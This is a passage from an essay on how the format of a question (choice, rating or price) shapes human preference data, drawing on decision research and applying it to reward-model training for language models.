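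The evidence on whether practice brings choices closer to the standard theory is mixed. Sugden reports that he and his colleagues found violations of the theory that often persisted after people had repeated the task for pay, sometimes in a market. Ferreira and Gravel, in *Revealing preference discovery*, also call the evidence mixed, but note that in several experiments choices moved towards the rational benchmark with experience. Sugden cites a 2001 article he co-wrote as evidence that violations persist, while Ferreira and Gravel cite the same article as evidence that choices converge.

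The hypothesis requires people to learn how their choices turned out, which paid raters rarely do. A shopper who buys bad coffee finds out by drinking it, but a rater who approves an answer with a wrong dose usually hears nothing more about it. The feedback raters do get tends to come from the developer, for example as a score for agreement with the developer's own labels. Raters may then converge across formats because they have learned the developer's standard rather than discovered a preference of their own.

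Plott's reasons for keeping the theory of rational behaviour were partly practical. In the abstract of *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets* (1986), he granted that direct tests can reject the theory, but said that economists retain it because no alternative "accomplishes so much". Developers could defend the Bradley-Terry model in the same way.

### Adding terms for raters, questions and formats

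Systematic error doesn't refute the view if the model can include it. Researchers who study exams have long dealt with strict and lenient markers by estimating each marker's strictness along with the quality of the work. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies such a model, the many-facet Rasch model, to summaries that people and AI judges scored from 1 to 5:

log [P(score c + 1) / P(score c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ

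Here θ is the quality of the summary, ρ is the strictness of the rater, δ is the difficulty of scoring well on the dimension being rated, such as coherence, and τ is the difficulty of moving from a score of c to c + 1. The τ terms allow for uneven steps between scores, as when raters are reluctant to give the top score.

Some of these terms matter more than others for conflicts between formats. If one rater scores both answers, the rater's strictness raises or lowers both scores without changing their order. If a strict rater scores A and a lenient one scores B, B gains an unearned advantage, which the model can remove. A format that raises every score by one point doesn't change the order either. But a term that depends on the output and the format together can reverse it, such as a bonus that lively answers receive only in comparisons. Most rater models leave out even the simpler interaction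 between rater and output. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that they usually assume a rater is equally strict with everything, which may be unrealistic.

Extra terms also make the view harder to refute. A model with a separate correction for every output in every format would fit any data. Followers of the mathematician Georg Rasch guard against this by choosing the model in advance. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) explain in *Rating the Raters* that these researchers treat a poor fit as information about the raters, the questions or the thing being measured, not as a reason to adjust the model.

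### When the terms need an anchor

Developers can estimate some of the corrections from the data alone. They can estimate how strict each rater is if several people score some of the same outputs. Without that overlap, they can't tell a strict rater from one who happened to receive bad answers. They can also easily isolate the effect of position by swapping the order of the same two answers. Suppose people pick A 70% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. In Bradley-Terry units these rates are 0.85 and 0. Half their sum, 0.42, is A's lead in quality, and half their difference, also 0.42, is the advantage of coming first. Without that advantage, A would win about 60% of the time.

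This works because everyone agrees that position should not count. Now suppose that many careful ratings put A ahead by 0.4, and many comparisons put B ahead by 0.6. The data establish that the formats differ by 1.0 on this pair, but at least three accounts fit equally well:

- A is better by 0.4, and comparisons favour B by 1.0.
- B is better by 0.6, and ratings favour A by 1.0.
- B is better by 0.1, and each format is off by 0.5 in opposite directions.

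More judgements would make the 0.4 and the 0.6 more precise but would not favour any of the three accounts, because people's behaviour alone does not determine what they prefer. To choose between the accounts, a developer needs information from outside the data, such as which answer gives the right dose or whether the user's problem later went away. The developer could also assume that one format is unbiased, but then the preference the model learns depends on that assumption.

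Sachdeva and Boudol compared human raters with nine AI models on ten questions about social media comments, from whether a comment was respectful to whether it called for genocide. They estimated the questions' difficulty on two scales, using one statistical model for people and another for AI, but only differences within a scale can be compared across scales. They therefore used the question about sentiment as an anchor, assuming it was equally hard on both scales and shifting the human scale to match. Relative to that anchor, the AI models had a much higher threshold for the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide. A different anchor would have moved every question's apparent discrepancy by the same amount. The two scales ranked the comments themselves similarly, with a correlation of 0.92.

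An anchor helps only if there is a preference to recover. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept that if someone picks A over B in 75% of contexts, it can be reasonable to train on this as a weak preference. But they point out that random utility models don't distinguish a weak preference from having no opinion and answering anyway, or from answers that follow features the trained model should not learn, such as the wording of the question or the order of the answers. A rater who clicks at random and one who finds two excellent answers equally good both choose A half the time, and a random utility model assigns no difference in utility in either case.

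Comparisons also cannot determine the size of a preference, because a gap of 0.4 with noise of 1 predicts the same choices as a gap of 0.8 with noise of 2. If 95% of raters prefer the neater of two layouts and 75% spot the error in a medical answer, Bradley-Terry assigns the layout a gap of 2.9 and the medical answer a gap of 1.1, regardless of which matters more to the people who will use the model. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no method relying only on such comparisons can systematically find the model people would most prefer, because it cannot weigh a corrected fact on one prompt against better style on another. They collected 25,000 judgements of how much people would pay for better answers, and found that models trained with this information did better on later tests. Willingness to pay could therefore be used to measure the size of a preference,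 but it is also a question format, and in Collins and James's experiment answers in money conflicted most with people's choices.

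## The view that the question creates the preference

Many psychologists doubt that people hold a preference before someone asks for it. On this view, people who choose, rate or price something unfamiliar rarely have an answer stored in memory, so they work one out from whatever the question brings to mind. A different wording or response scale brings other things to mind, so two formats can produce opposite answers even when the person makes no mistake in either.

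Slovic, a psychologist, introduces the idea that the question creates the preference in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) with a joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says "they ain't nothing till I call them". Random utility theory matches the first umpire's view, because it assumes a true value that people report with error. Slovic thinks the evidence mostly supports the third umpire's view.

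### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on another

In the late 1960s Slovic and his colleague Sarah Lichtenstein noticed that people attend mainly to the probabilities when they choose between gambles, and mainly to the amounts of money when they price them. They reasoned that, for some pairs of gambles, people would therefore choose one but put a higher price on the other.

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested this with pairs of bets that had about the same average payoff. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. In the first experiment, 173 students picked the bet they would rather play from each pair. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time and named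 the lowest price at which they would sell each. In the second experiment, people instead named the highest price they would pay for each bet. In the third, 14 students received long individual instruction, gave three rounds of answers, and then played the bets on a roulette wheel for real money.

| Experiment | Chose the safe bet, priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot, priced the safe bet higher |
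|---|---|---|
| Selling prices, imaginary money | 42.5% | 3.1% |
| Buying prices, imaginary money | 27.1% | 12.7% |
| Selling prices, real money | 32.1% | 4.8% |

In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 students priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. They preferred the safe bet about as strongly when they went on to reverse (an average of 3.10 on a four-point scale) as when they didn't (3.06). If the reversals were noise, they should have occurred mostly when the preference was weak.

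Lichtenstein and Slovic also checked whether any amount of noise could produce these figures. Suppose people truly prefer the safe bet in a share p of cases, and misreport at one rate when choosing and another when pricing. Let a and d be the shares of answers that favour the safe bet both times and the long shot both times, and let b and c be the shares of the two kinds of reversal. Whatever the two error rates are,

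p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c))

The left side can never exceed 0.25, but the right side exceeded it in all three experiments. This test assumes that people misreport equally often whichever bet they prefer. Collins and James later dropped that assumption, but their noise model still couldn't reproduce the lopsided pattern.

The second experiment had 49 pairs of bets, enough to show which features mattered in each format. Possible losses affected choices but not prices. People chose the safe bet 73% of the time when the long shot carried the larger loss, and 34% when it carried the smaller one. Possible winnings affected only prices.

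One student in the real-money experiment was almost perfectly consistent within each format. According to a transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, he chose the safe bet three times out of three, but he priced it at 400 points every time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. Repeating only one of the questions would have suggested a firm preference, for the safe bet if he was choosing and for the long shot if he was pricing.

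The experimenters then tried to talk the students out of their reversals. They explained that someone could sell this student the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet he liked better, and buy that back for 400. He would again hold no bets, but he would have 150 fewer points than when he started. Of the 11 students they interviewed, six changed an answer after a little persuasion and three only after hearing this argument. Two refused, saying their answers reflected their true feelings.

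In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott published experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed 13 other possible explanations for the reversals, including weak incentives, strategic bargaining and the presence of psychologists, and set up their experiments to rule them out. In one experiment, people who chose the safe bet priced the long shot higher 56% of the time when the answers were hypothetical and 70% when real money was at stake. Other economists raised the stakes or put the cash on the desk in front of people, and the reversals persisted.

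Reversals could also come from circular choices rather than from the change in format. In 1990 Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman separated the two explanations by adding a sum of cash that lay between a person's two prices. Someone who preferred the long shot to the cash, the cash to the safe bet, and the safe bet to the long shot was choosing in a circle. Only 10% of reversals fitted this pattern. In most of the others, people had priced the long shot above the cash but took the cash when offered a choice between the two. Slovic calls this overpricing but adds that the term doesn't imply the choice was the true preference.

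### How a format changes what counts

Psychologists have proposed several mechanisms, and each makes a different prediction about model outputs.

According to scale compatibility, people give more weight to an attribute when it is in the same units as their answer. Someone pricing a bet in dollars starts from the dollar prize and adjusts downwards, usually too little. When Slovic, Dale Griffin and Tversky replaced some of the cash prizes with prizes such as a week's cinema pass or a dinner for two, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Reversals also occur without gambling. When people were asked about $1,600 in 18 months and $2,500 in five years, 74% chose the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher price on the later one. For model outputs, asking what people would pay should favour qualities with an obvious cash value, such as code that saves an hour of work. Asking for a numerical rating should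 favour things raters can count, such as errors or missed instructions.

The prominence effect is people's tendency to give the most important attribute more weight when they choose between options than when they adjust one option to match another. Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic (1988) described two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When people chose between them, 67% picked the programme that saved more lives. Other people did a matching task, in which they filled in a missing figure to make the programmes equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. People who are choosing can go by the most important attribute, which is easy to justify, whereas matching requires them to decide how much money a life is worth.

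In *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, Fischer and Hawkins (1993) found that when people judged how strongly they preferred an option, their answers resembled choices. When people gave options a money value, their answers resembled those from matching tasks. Ratings fell between the two. If raters think accuracy matters most, they should therefore favour the more accurate answer more often when comparing answers than when rating them. Asking them to also label how strong their preference is shouldn't change this much.

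Preferences can also depend on whether people see the options together or separately. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked students how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger dictionary, about $27 against $19. Those who saw only one offered more for the intact dictionary, about $24 against $20, though this second difference could have been due to chance. A torn cover is easy to judge without a comparison, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot. Because every student answered with a price, the response scale can't explain the reversal.

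In another study, Hsee also measured how easy each attribute was to judge. Students evaluated applicants for a programming job who differed in their grades and in how many programs they had written in a fictional language. After naming a salary, students who had seen only one applicant rated their understanding of the grades at 3.7 on a four-point scale and their understanding of the programming experience at 2.1. As Hsee predicted, the applicant with better grades received higher salary offers when each student saw only one applicant, and the more experienced applicant did when students saw both. Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein later reviewed many studies with similar reversals.

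An answer's factual accuracy, like the number of entries in a dictionary, is often hard to judge without a comparison. A rater who doesn't know the right dose of a medicine may see nothing wrong with an answer that gives a false one. If a second answer gives a different dose, the rater can see that they can't both be right and may look it up. Tone and layout are easy to judge either way. Accuracy should therefore carry more weight in comparisons than in ratings of single answers when the two answers contradict each other, but not when both contain the same mistake.

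Query theory, one of several approaches to choice covered in *Mindful Judgment and Decision Making* (Weber and Johnson, 2009), instead explains the change by what people remember. On this theory, people answer a question by asking themselves a series of smaller ones, and the thoughts they produce first make later thoughts harder to recall. The owner of a mug thinks first of reasons to keep it, while a buyer thinks first of reasons to keep the money, so owners ask for more than buyers offer. In 2007 Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan had people list their reasons in the opposite order, and the gap largely closed. Asking raters to list an answer's faults before scoring it should therefore produce lower scores than asking them to list its strengths first. Raters may also rank answers differently when asked which is worse rather than which is better.

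### A reversal without any error

Suppose a rater judges answer A to be accurate but hard to read, and answer B to be less accurate but clear. These judgements stay the same whether the rater compares the answers or rates them, but the weights change. The rater gives accuracy a weight of 0.7 and readability 0.3 in a comparison, and 0.4 and 0.6 in a rating.

| Answer | Accuracy | Readability | Value in a comparison | Value in a rating |
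|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 6.6 | 7.2 |

A wins the comparison, but B gets the higher rating. Neither result contains noise, so more data wouldn't remove the conflict. The order changes when the weight on accuracy crosses 4/7, or about 0.57.

Suppose a developer pools both kinds of data, and the reward model learns an average of the two sets of weights, in proportion to each kind's share of the data. With equal shares, accuracy gets a weight of 0.55 and B scores higher than A, 6.90 to 6.75. If comparisons make up 60% of the data, the weight rises to 0.58 and A scores higher, 6.90 to 6.84. The developer may have chosen the mix for its cost, but the mix determines which answer the model learns to give.

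The weights can be tested, unlike a separate correction for every output in every format. A researcher could estimate them from some pairs, use them to predict which other pairs will reverse and in which direction, and drop the hypothesis if the predictions fail.

The explanations that Bansal and colleagues collected fit some of these mechanisms, but they come from only 50 pairs. In the case described in their abstract, accuracy counted for more in the comparison than in the ratings. The prominence effect would predict this if accuracy was the more important attribute, and Hsee's hypothesis would predict it if accuracy was harder to judge alone. But in the pair about peeling oranges, the instructions counted for more in the ratings.

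If following instructions was the most important attribute, the prominence effect gives the wrong prediction for the oranges, and Hsee's hypothesis does better. A rater can see that an answer lacks a blank without comparing it to another, but may need to see a livelier answer before a plain question seems "boring in comparison". One of Lichtenstein and Slovic's students similarly said a bet's worth had changed "because it wasn't being compared with something". But it is easy to find a mechanism for each case after reading the explanation. People's accounts of their own choices are also weak evidence, since in experiments on choice blindness many people explain choices they never made. A better test would be to ask raters who have seen only one answer, following Hsee, how well they could judge each of its attributes.

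### Answers with no opinion behind them

All these mechanisms assume that the person cares about something in the options. The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many survey answers come from people who don't. He studied Americans who had answered the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Their answers on whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business changed as though a small group held firm views and everyone else answered at random. Converse called such answers non-attitudes. Later survey researchers attributed them partly to people's wish to cooperate or to avoid looking ignorant.

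Ghafouri and colleagues apply this distinction to raters, and illustrate it with repeated and near-identical items from two datasets of human ratings. They divide responses into four kinds:

| Kind of response | What lies behind it | Proposed handling |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the rater answers because the task requires it | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgement built from whatever stands out at the time | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
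| Measurement artefact | A failure of the task, such as confusion over the instructions | Fix the question or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps not yet a firm one | Train on it, and represent disagreements between people |

Several checks have been proposed for telling genuine preferences from non-attitudes and constructed preferences. If a person's answers change when the same question is repeated, that suggests a non-attitude, meaning the person has no real opinion. If the answers change when the question is reworded without changing its meaning, that suggests a preference constructed by the question. A genuine preference should stay the same in both cases, predict what the person does, and fit the person's other attitudes. Consistency checks don't detect raters who interpret a question differently. If one rater always reads "helpful" as "informative"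 and another always reads it as "emotionally supportive", both will look reliable while answering different questions. Developers would need to interview raters or analyse groups of related questions to detect this difference.

The distinctions matter for training because each kind of answer needs different treatment. A developer who treats a non-attitude as a weak preference trains the model on an answer that reflects no preference, while one who discards constructed preferences may lose real information about what raters care about. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore reject the idea that a richer noise model makes their categories unnecessary. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering or weighting answers by category would produce better reward models.

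The boundaries are also hard to draw from behaviour alone. Both non-attitudes and constructed preferences can produce unstable answers, so Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish them partly by content. They call an unstable answer a non-attitude if the material gives no plausible basis for a preference, as with a routine greeting, and a constructed preference if several reasonable standards apply. The researcher therefore has to judge what a person could reasonably care about. A constructed preference can also produce stable answers. The student who priced the long shot higher three times would pass a repetition check in each format, and only a check across formats would show that his preference depended on the question.

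### Whether a constructed preference leaves anything to learn

A reward model may still have something real to learn if people construct their preferences when asked, because an answer worked out on the spot need not be arbitrary. Most people have no stored answer to 17 × 24, yet every correct method gives 408. A rater may likewise work out a preference from values that stay the same. In the example of accuracy and readability, the judgements of the two answers were the same in both formats, and only the trade-off changed.

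For many pairs, the relative weight of accuracy and readability hardly matters. If A is both more accurate and easier to read, it wins under any positive weights. A would also win in both formats if B stayed easier to read but its accuracy were 2 instead of 6. Construction should therefore cause few reversals when one answer is much better, and more when the answers have different strengths, as when one is cautious and the other direct.

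People's preferences also depend less on the question when the options are familiar. Slovic applies the theory to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, and does not claim that people build every preference from nothing. Eloïse Coupey, Julie Irwin and John Payne (1998) found that choosing and matching disagreed less for kinds of product that people knew well. A programmer may have a settled view of the trade-offs between two fixes for a common bug, but probably has less experience to draw on when comparing two poems or two replies to a grieving stranger.

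Some constructed judgements are also plainly mistaken. Hsee (1998) found that when people each saw only one set of dinnerware, they valued a set of 24 intact pieces more than a set with the same 24 pieces, several more intact ones and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets valued the larger one more. Anyone can throw away the broken pieces, so the larger set is in fact better, even if people's valuations of single sets don't reflect it.

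Economists found conditions that suppress reversals between choices and prices. Slovic reports that two teams eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Collins and James say only that the published version of one of these studies, by James Cox and Grether, reduced them. People can escape the penalty either by lowering their price for the long shot or by starting to choose it. Either change makes their answers agree, so a defender of stable preferences who says the market helped people discover what they wanted still has to show that one of the answers matches a preference they held before.

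Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2003) showed that an arbitrary number can affect how much people offer for products while leaving the order of their offers sensible, a pattern they called coherent arbitrariness. They asked students to turn the last two digits of their social security number into a price, say whether they would buy various products at that price, and then state the most they would pay for each. Students with the highest numbers offered about $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and those with the lowest about $16. Yet nearly all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for a highly rated wine than for a lesser one.

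Ratings may work the same way. A rater whose first few answers happen to be poor might give the next decent one a 6 and score every later answer consistently with that 6. The order of the scores would then contain information that the 6 alone did not. Similarly, if an early question about willingness to pay sets the level of a person's prices, those prices may still show which improvements matter most to that person, but differences between people's prices would partly reflect their starting points.

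For the pairs where the trade-off matters, the developer's choice of format helps create the preference that the model learns. Slovic, Lichtenstein and Robin Gregory faced the same problem in 1993 with surveys that asked people to put a price on environmental improvements. They argued that survey designers should work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects". This meant breaking a complex value into parts and leading people explicitly through the trade-offs. The rubrics now common in post-training already score qualities such as accuracy and readability separately, but someone still has to set the weights for combining the scores. If raters have no settled weights, the developer must either choose them or design a procedure through which raters can form them. Either choice needs a justification other than that it reveals what people already wanted.

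## The view that a preference is what holds across formats

A developer can also avoid choosing between formats by counting a person as preferring answer A to answer B only if they favour A under every reasonable way of asking. On this view, where the formats conflict, there is no preference for a model to learn. Applying it requires only a record of what people chose in each format, without assuming a latent utility or a theory of how raters think.

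### Choice with frames

Two pairs of economists developed the idea independently. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, describe a choice situation by the set A of available options and the frame f, which is observable information that affects the choice but is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options. Examples are the order of candidates on a ballot and an online shop's default option. The same person may pick x from {x, y} in one frame and y in another. Salant and Rubinstein's relation ranks x above y only if the person picks x from the pair in every frame.

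Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, set a stricter condition. They say that a person unambiguously chooses x over y, written x P\* y, if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever else is on offer and in every frame the analyst admits.

The stricter condition rules out cycles. Suppose that x P\* y, y P\* z and z P\* x, and offer the person all three options. They can't choose y because x is available, z because y is, or x because z is. But people always choose something, so the cycle is impossible. Choices from pairs alone don't rule out cycles, since someone could pick x over y, y over z and z over x in every frame. Raters often see outputs only in pairs, but the problem disappears if separate ratings count as one of the formats, because numerical ratings can't form a cycle.

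Bernheim and Rangel also prove that when a person picks an option in some admissible frame, no other available option is unambiguously better under P\*. Every other rule with this property leaves more pairs of options unranked.

### Three answers in two formats

Ratings aren't choices, so to apply the rule to them, a developer has to treat the higher-rated answer as the one the rater would choose, and equal ratings as a willingness to accept either. Suppose a rater gives answer A a 6 and answers B and C a 5 each, but picks B over A, A over C and B over C in direct comparisons.

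| Pair | Ratings favour | Comparison favours | Unambiguous choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B | None |
| A and C | A | A | A over C |
| B and C | Neither | B | None |

Only the preference for A over C holds across formats. The developer would train the reward model to score A above C and leave the other two pairs open. If the language model had to return one of the three answers, either A or B would be acceptable.

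B over C fails because the tied ratings imply that the rater would have accepted C. Bernheim and Rangel also define a looser relation, in which x ranks above y if the person never accepts y without also accepting x, and at least once accepts x but not y. B ranks above C under this relation, but the relation can contain cycles.

The treatment of ties greatly affects how many pairs can be ranked in the human data from the 2023 experiment. Bansal and colleagues found that both formats favoured the same answer on 27.3% of pairs, about 137 of 500, and the strict rule would rank only those. The looser rule would also rank the 45.0% of pairs on which only one format produced a tie, for a total of 72.3%. There is a case for the looser rule here, because a seven-point scale produces many ties between answers that raters can tell apart.

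Some of the surviving rankings are probably due to chance. If the verdicts in the two formats had been unrelated, but each format had kept its overall mix of verdicts, the two would still have favoured the same answer on about 20% of pairs. The rule is also meant for one person's choices, but in this experiment different people worked in each format.

Requiring that a rater never reverse a choice is a problem when raters make random slips. A rater who slips 5% of the time has only a 36% chance of giving the same verdict 20 times in a row, so collecting more answers would leave fewer unambiguous choices. The developer would first have to average out the slips within each format and then look for agreement across formats. The view therefore requires a theory of random error, though not a theory of what people really want.

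### From individuals to populations

Most raters judge a given pair in only one format, so nobody can check directly whether they would have answered differently in another. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show how to estimate the pattern from group totals. Suppose that 60% of raters choose answer x over answer y when x comes first, and 45% when it comes second. The method rests on four assumptions:

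- The order doesn't change which answer a rater prefers.
- Chance decides which order each rater sees.
- A rater who would make the same choice in both orders prefers the answer they choose.
- Nobody moves against the frame, which here means that nobody picks x only when it comes second.

Under these assumptions, anyone who picks x in second place would also have picked it in first place, so 45% of raters always choose x. The 40% who reject x in first place would also have rejected it in second place, so they always choose y. The remaining 15% follow the order. Among the consistent raters, the share who prefer x is

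0.45/(0.45 + 0.40) ≈ 0.53

The share of the whole population that prefers x is less certain. It is 45% if everyone who follows the order prefers y, and 60% if they all prefer x, so the data don't show whether a majority prefers x. The Bradley-Terry correction for position also gives about 53%, but applies that figure to everyone, including the 15% whose preferences can't be inferred from their choices.

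Without the fourth assumption, the bounds on the population widen from 45–60% to 5–100%. Raters who click at random violate it, because some of them will pick x only when it comes second. If a fifth of the raters clicked at random, 35% always chose x, 30% always chose y and 15% chose whichever came first, the totals would again be 60% and 45%. The method would put the share of consistent raters at 85%, when the true share is 65%.

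The assumption is plausible for the order of the answers, since few people would reject an answer because it came first. It is harder to defend when the two formats are ratings and comparisons. Seeing two answers together may make one rater stricter about accuracy and another stricter about style, and these changes could move their choices in opposite directions.

### Reward models that allow for context

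*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' answers but isn't an input to the reward model. Its examples include who the rater is and which criterion the rater applied. If a developer pools ratings and comparisons without recording which is which, the format becomes hidden context too.

They prove that training on comparisons and training on ratings combine hidden contexts differently. A reward model trained on comparisons ranks outputs by their Borda count, which is the average chance that an output beats the others. One fitted to numerical utilities by least squares ranks outputs by their average utility. Suppose that eight raters give A a 5 and B a 6, and two raters give A a 7 and B a 1. A has the higher average, 5.4 to 5.0, but eight of the ten raters would choose B. Each rater's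 preference is the same in both formats, but the results differ because a comparison doesn't record how strongly each person prefers one output to the other.

This may explain some of the reversals Bansal and colleagues found, because they averaged the ratings but took a majority vote on the comparisons. A developer who wants to learn what holds across formats should therefore apply the rule to each rater's answers before combining them across raters.

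Siththaranjan and colleagues propose reward models that give each output a distribution of possible scores instead of a single score. They tested the idea on a dataset in which raters had judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. In one version of the model, the outputs explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data. On the combined data, the figure fell to 53%. The drop showed that relevant information was missing, even though the model was not given the criterion used for each pair.

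They then used the distributions to make the reward model more cautious. On jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into a harmful answer, another version of the model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 32% of the time when it used average scores, but only 13% of the time when it used the 1st percentile of each distribution. This change did not reduce its accuracy in judging helpfulness. An ordinary reward model trained on the same data scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time.

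Scoring outputs by a low percentile resembles requiring agreement across formats, since an output must do fairly well in nearly every context to get a high score. But a distribution doesn't record which score belongs to which context. Suppose A is worth 5 in one format and 7 in the other. If B is worth 4 and 6, A wins in both formats. If B is worth 6 and 4, B wins in the first format and A wins in the second. Each output's distribution is the same in both cases, so the reward model can't distinguish agreement from conflict.

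*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) later examined how well such distributions match real disagreement by comparing a model's distributions with repeated human ratings of the same outputs. The ratings often fell into clusters or opposing camps, which an average would hide. The model's distributions had several peaks more often where people disagreed more.

However, comparisons alone can't determine the scale of these distributions, just as they can't determine the size of a preference. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) resolves the ambiguity by adding two coarse quality labels as anchors. A related limit is that infinitely many mixtures of individual preferences can produce the same percentages in comparisons. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) therefore fits a set of reward functions to those percentages without trying to identify the real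 groups of raters.

Another approach is to make the context an input. *MiCRo* (2025) combines several Bradley-Terry models and weights them according to the prompt. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) infers a new person's reward function from a few of their choices. A developer could also make the format an input and learn a score r(output, format). The NVIDIA reward model that predicts both a ranking and a helpfulness score comes close to this.

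Cheung and Masatlioglu (2025), in *Frame-Dependent Random Utility*, give a formal model of this kind for shopping. A product is worth u(x) normally and u(x) + v(x) when the shop recommends it, where v(x) is never negative. The model can be tested. Suppose 70% of shoppers choose product a when the shop recommends nothing, 45% when it recommends only b or only c, and 10% when it recommends both. Each recommendation alone draws 25% of shoppers away from a. If a recommendation only raises the value of the recommended product, the two together can draw away at most 50%, so at least 20% should still choose a, and the 10% figure would refute the model.

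A format-dependent score could fail in a similar way. If an answer's value in a comparison depends on the answer next to it, as Hsee's experiments with dictionaries and job applicants suggest, the reward model also needs the other answer as an input.

Even an accurate model of this kind only predicts what raters would say in each format, but reinforcement learning needs a single reward. To follow the view, a developer could reward a change to an output only if it raised the predicted score in every admissible format.

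### Whether enough is left to train on

Bernheim and Rangel concede that their relation may be "extremely coarse" when choices conflict severely. In the 2023 data, almost three-quarters of the pairs had no strict ranking with just two formats. Adding a third format could only remove more rankings.

Gaps alone do not make the data unusable. Developers already discard pairs they consider uninformative, as Meta did with weak preferences for Llama 3. They can also fill some gaps by inference. In *Empirical Welfare Economics*, Chambers and Echenique (2022) start from the incomplete rankings that shoppers' purchases reveal and extend them by assuming that preferences are transitive, that more of every good is better, and that if two bundles are each at least as good as a third, a mixture of the two is as well.

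Two of these assumptions have counterparts for model outputs. If people prefer A to B and B to C in every format, a developer might infer that they prefer A to C, although P\* alone doesn't guarantee it. Correcting an error in an answer should also make people prefer it to the original, if nothing else changes. The third doesn't carry over, because outputs such as poems can't be averaged.

A bigger problem is that the pairs whose preferences hold across formats are unlikely to be typical. Preferences are more likely to reverse when one output is more accurate and the other is more readable, so these pairs tend to be dropped. A reward model trained on the remaining pairs would learn little about how to weigh accuracy against readability, but it would still give every output a score. Those scores would favor one quality over the other by accident, which is what the developer wanted to avoid.

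Training the model to give A and B equal scores wouldn't leave the question open either, because a slight improvement to A would put it ahead of B even if the formats still conflicted. A developer who wants to keep it open needs a reward model that can leave a pair unranked and a training method that can use that result.

### Who decides which formats count

Someone has to decide which features are frames and which matter. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would stay the same if somebody else made the choice. A red car is still red when another person picks it, so its colour is a feature of the car, while a time limit is part of how the choice is made. By this test, the rating scale and the number of answers on the screen are usually frames, since the user typically receives one answer and no scale. Wording is harder to classify because a new wording may ask for a different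 judgement, in which case conflicting replies don't show that a preference is unstable.

Bernheim and Rangel would also exclude situations in which people misperceive their options. If someone chooses differently when part of the information is in writing, but they had to read it in a dark room, the analyst should disregard that choice. A developer could likewise disregard a comparison if the rater didn't notice that a response gave the wrong dose.

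They are sceptical of two other ways to settle conflicts. The first is to follow the choice people make in most frames, but an analyst could change the majority by adding near-identical frames, and people may judge best in an unusual frame. The second is to ask people which of their choices should count, but this is another choice with its own frame, and it could conflict with the earlier ones. A developer therefore needs other grounds for trusting one format over another.

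If the developer includes too many frames, there may be no preference that holds in all of them. Salant and Rubinstein describe a shopper who multiplies the appeal of each product by the number of advertisements for it. With enough advertising, the shopper would choose any product over any other, so no preference between products holds in every frame.

If all the frames the developer uses share a bias, checking for agreement across them will not remove it. When people favor confidence in both ratings and comparisons, a confident answer with the wrong dose will win in both. Goldin and Reck acknowledge the same limit in their method. If a bias affects every frame they observe, they will mistake it for a preference.

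Salant and Rubinstein raise a related objection to their own relation. Suppose a person notices options in a fixed order, considers only the first few, and picks the best of those. The relation then ranks x above y only if the person both prefers x and notices it earlier. This gives attention and preference the same role, so a better answer wouldn't rank above a worse one that the person notices first.

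Bernheim and Rangel can reply that they never claimed to uncover what lies behind choices. In their view, choices arguably deserve respect because they are choices. That reply is more convincing when applied to shoppers spending their own money than to raters, who usually judge answers that somebody else will use.

### People who follow the frame

The 53% in the earlier example describes only consistent raters. If the people who follow the frame have no opinion, that may be the right figure, and Goldin and Reck accept it as a possible end point. If they do have preferences, these may differ from those of the consistent raters.

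Goldin and Reck found signs of such a difference in pension data from a large US company. About 49% of new employees joined the plan when they had to sign up, and 86% when the company enrolled them by default. Under the four assumptions, 63% of employees were consistent, and 78% of those preferred to be in the plan. When employees were grouped by pay, age, sex and race, groups with a higher share of consistent employees tended to favour the plan more.

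After adjusting for those characteristics, Goldin and Reck estimated that 71% of the employees who followed the default preferred to be in the plan. A different model, in which people stick with the default when they have little to gain from choosing, gave 56%. Both estimates fit the enrolment figures, so the answer depends on why people follow the default.

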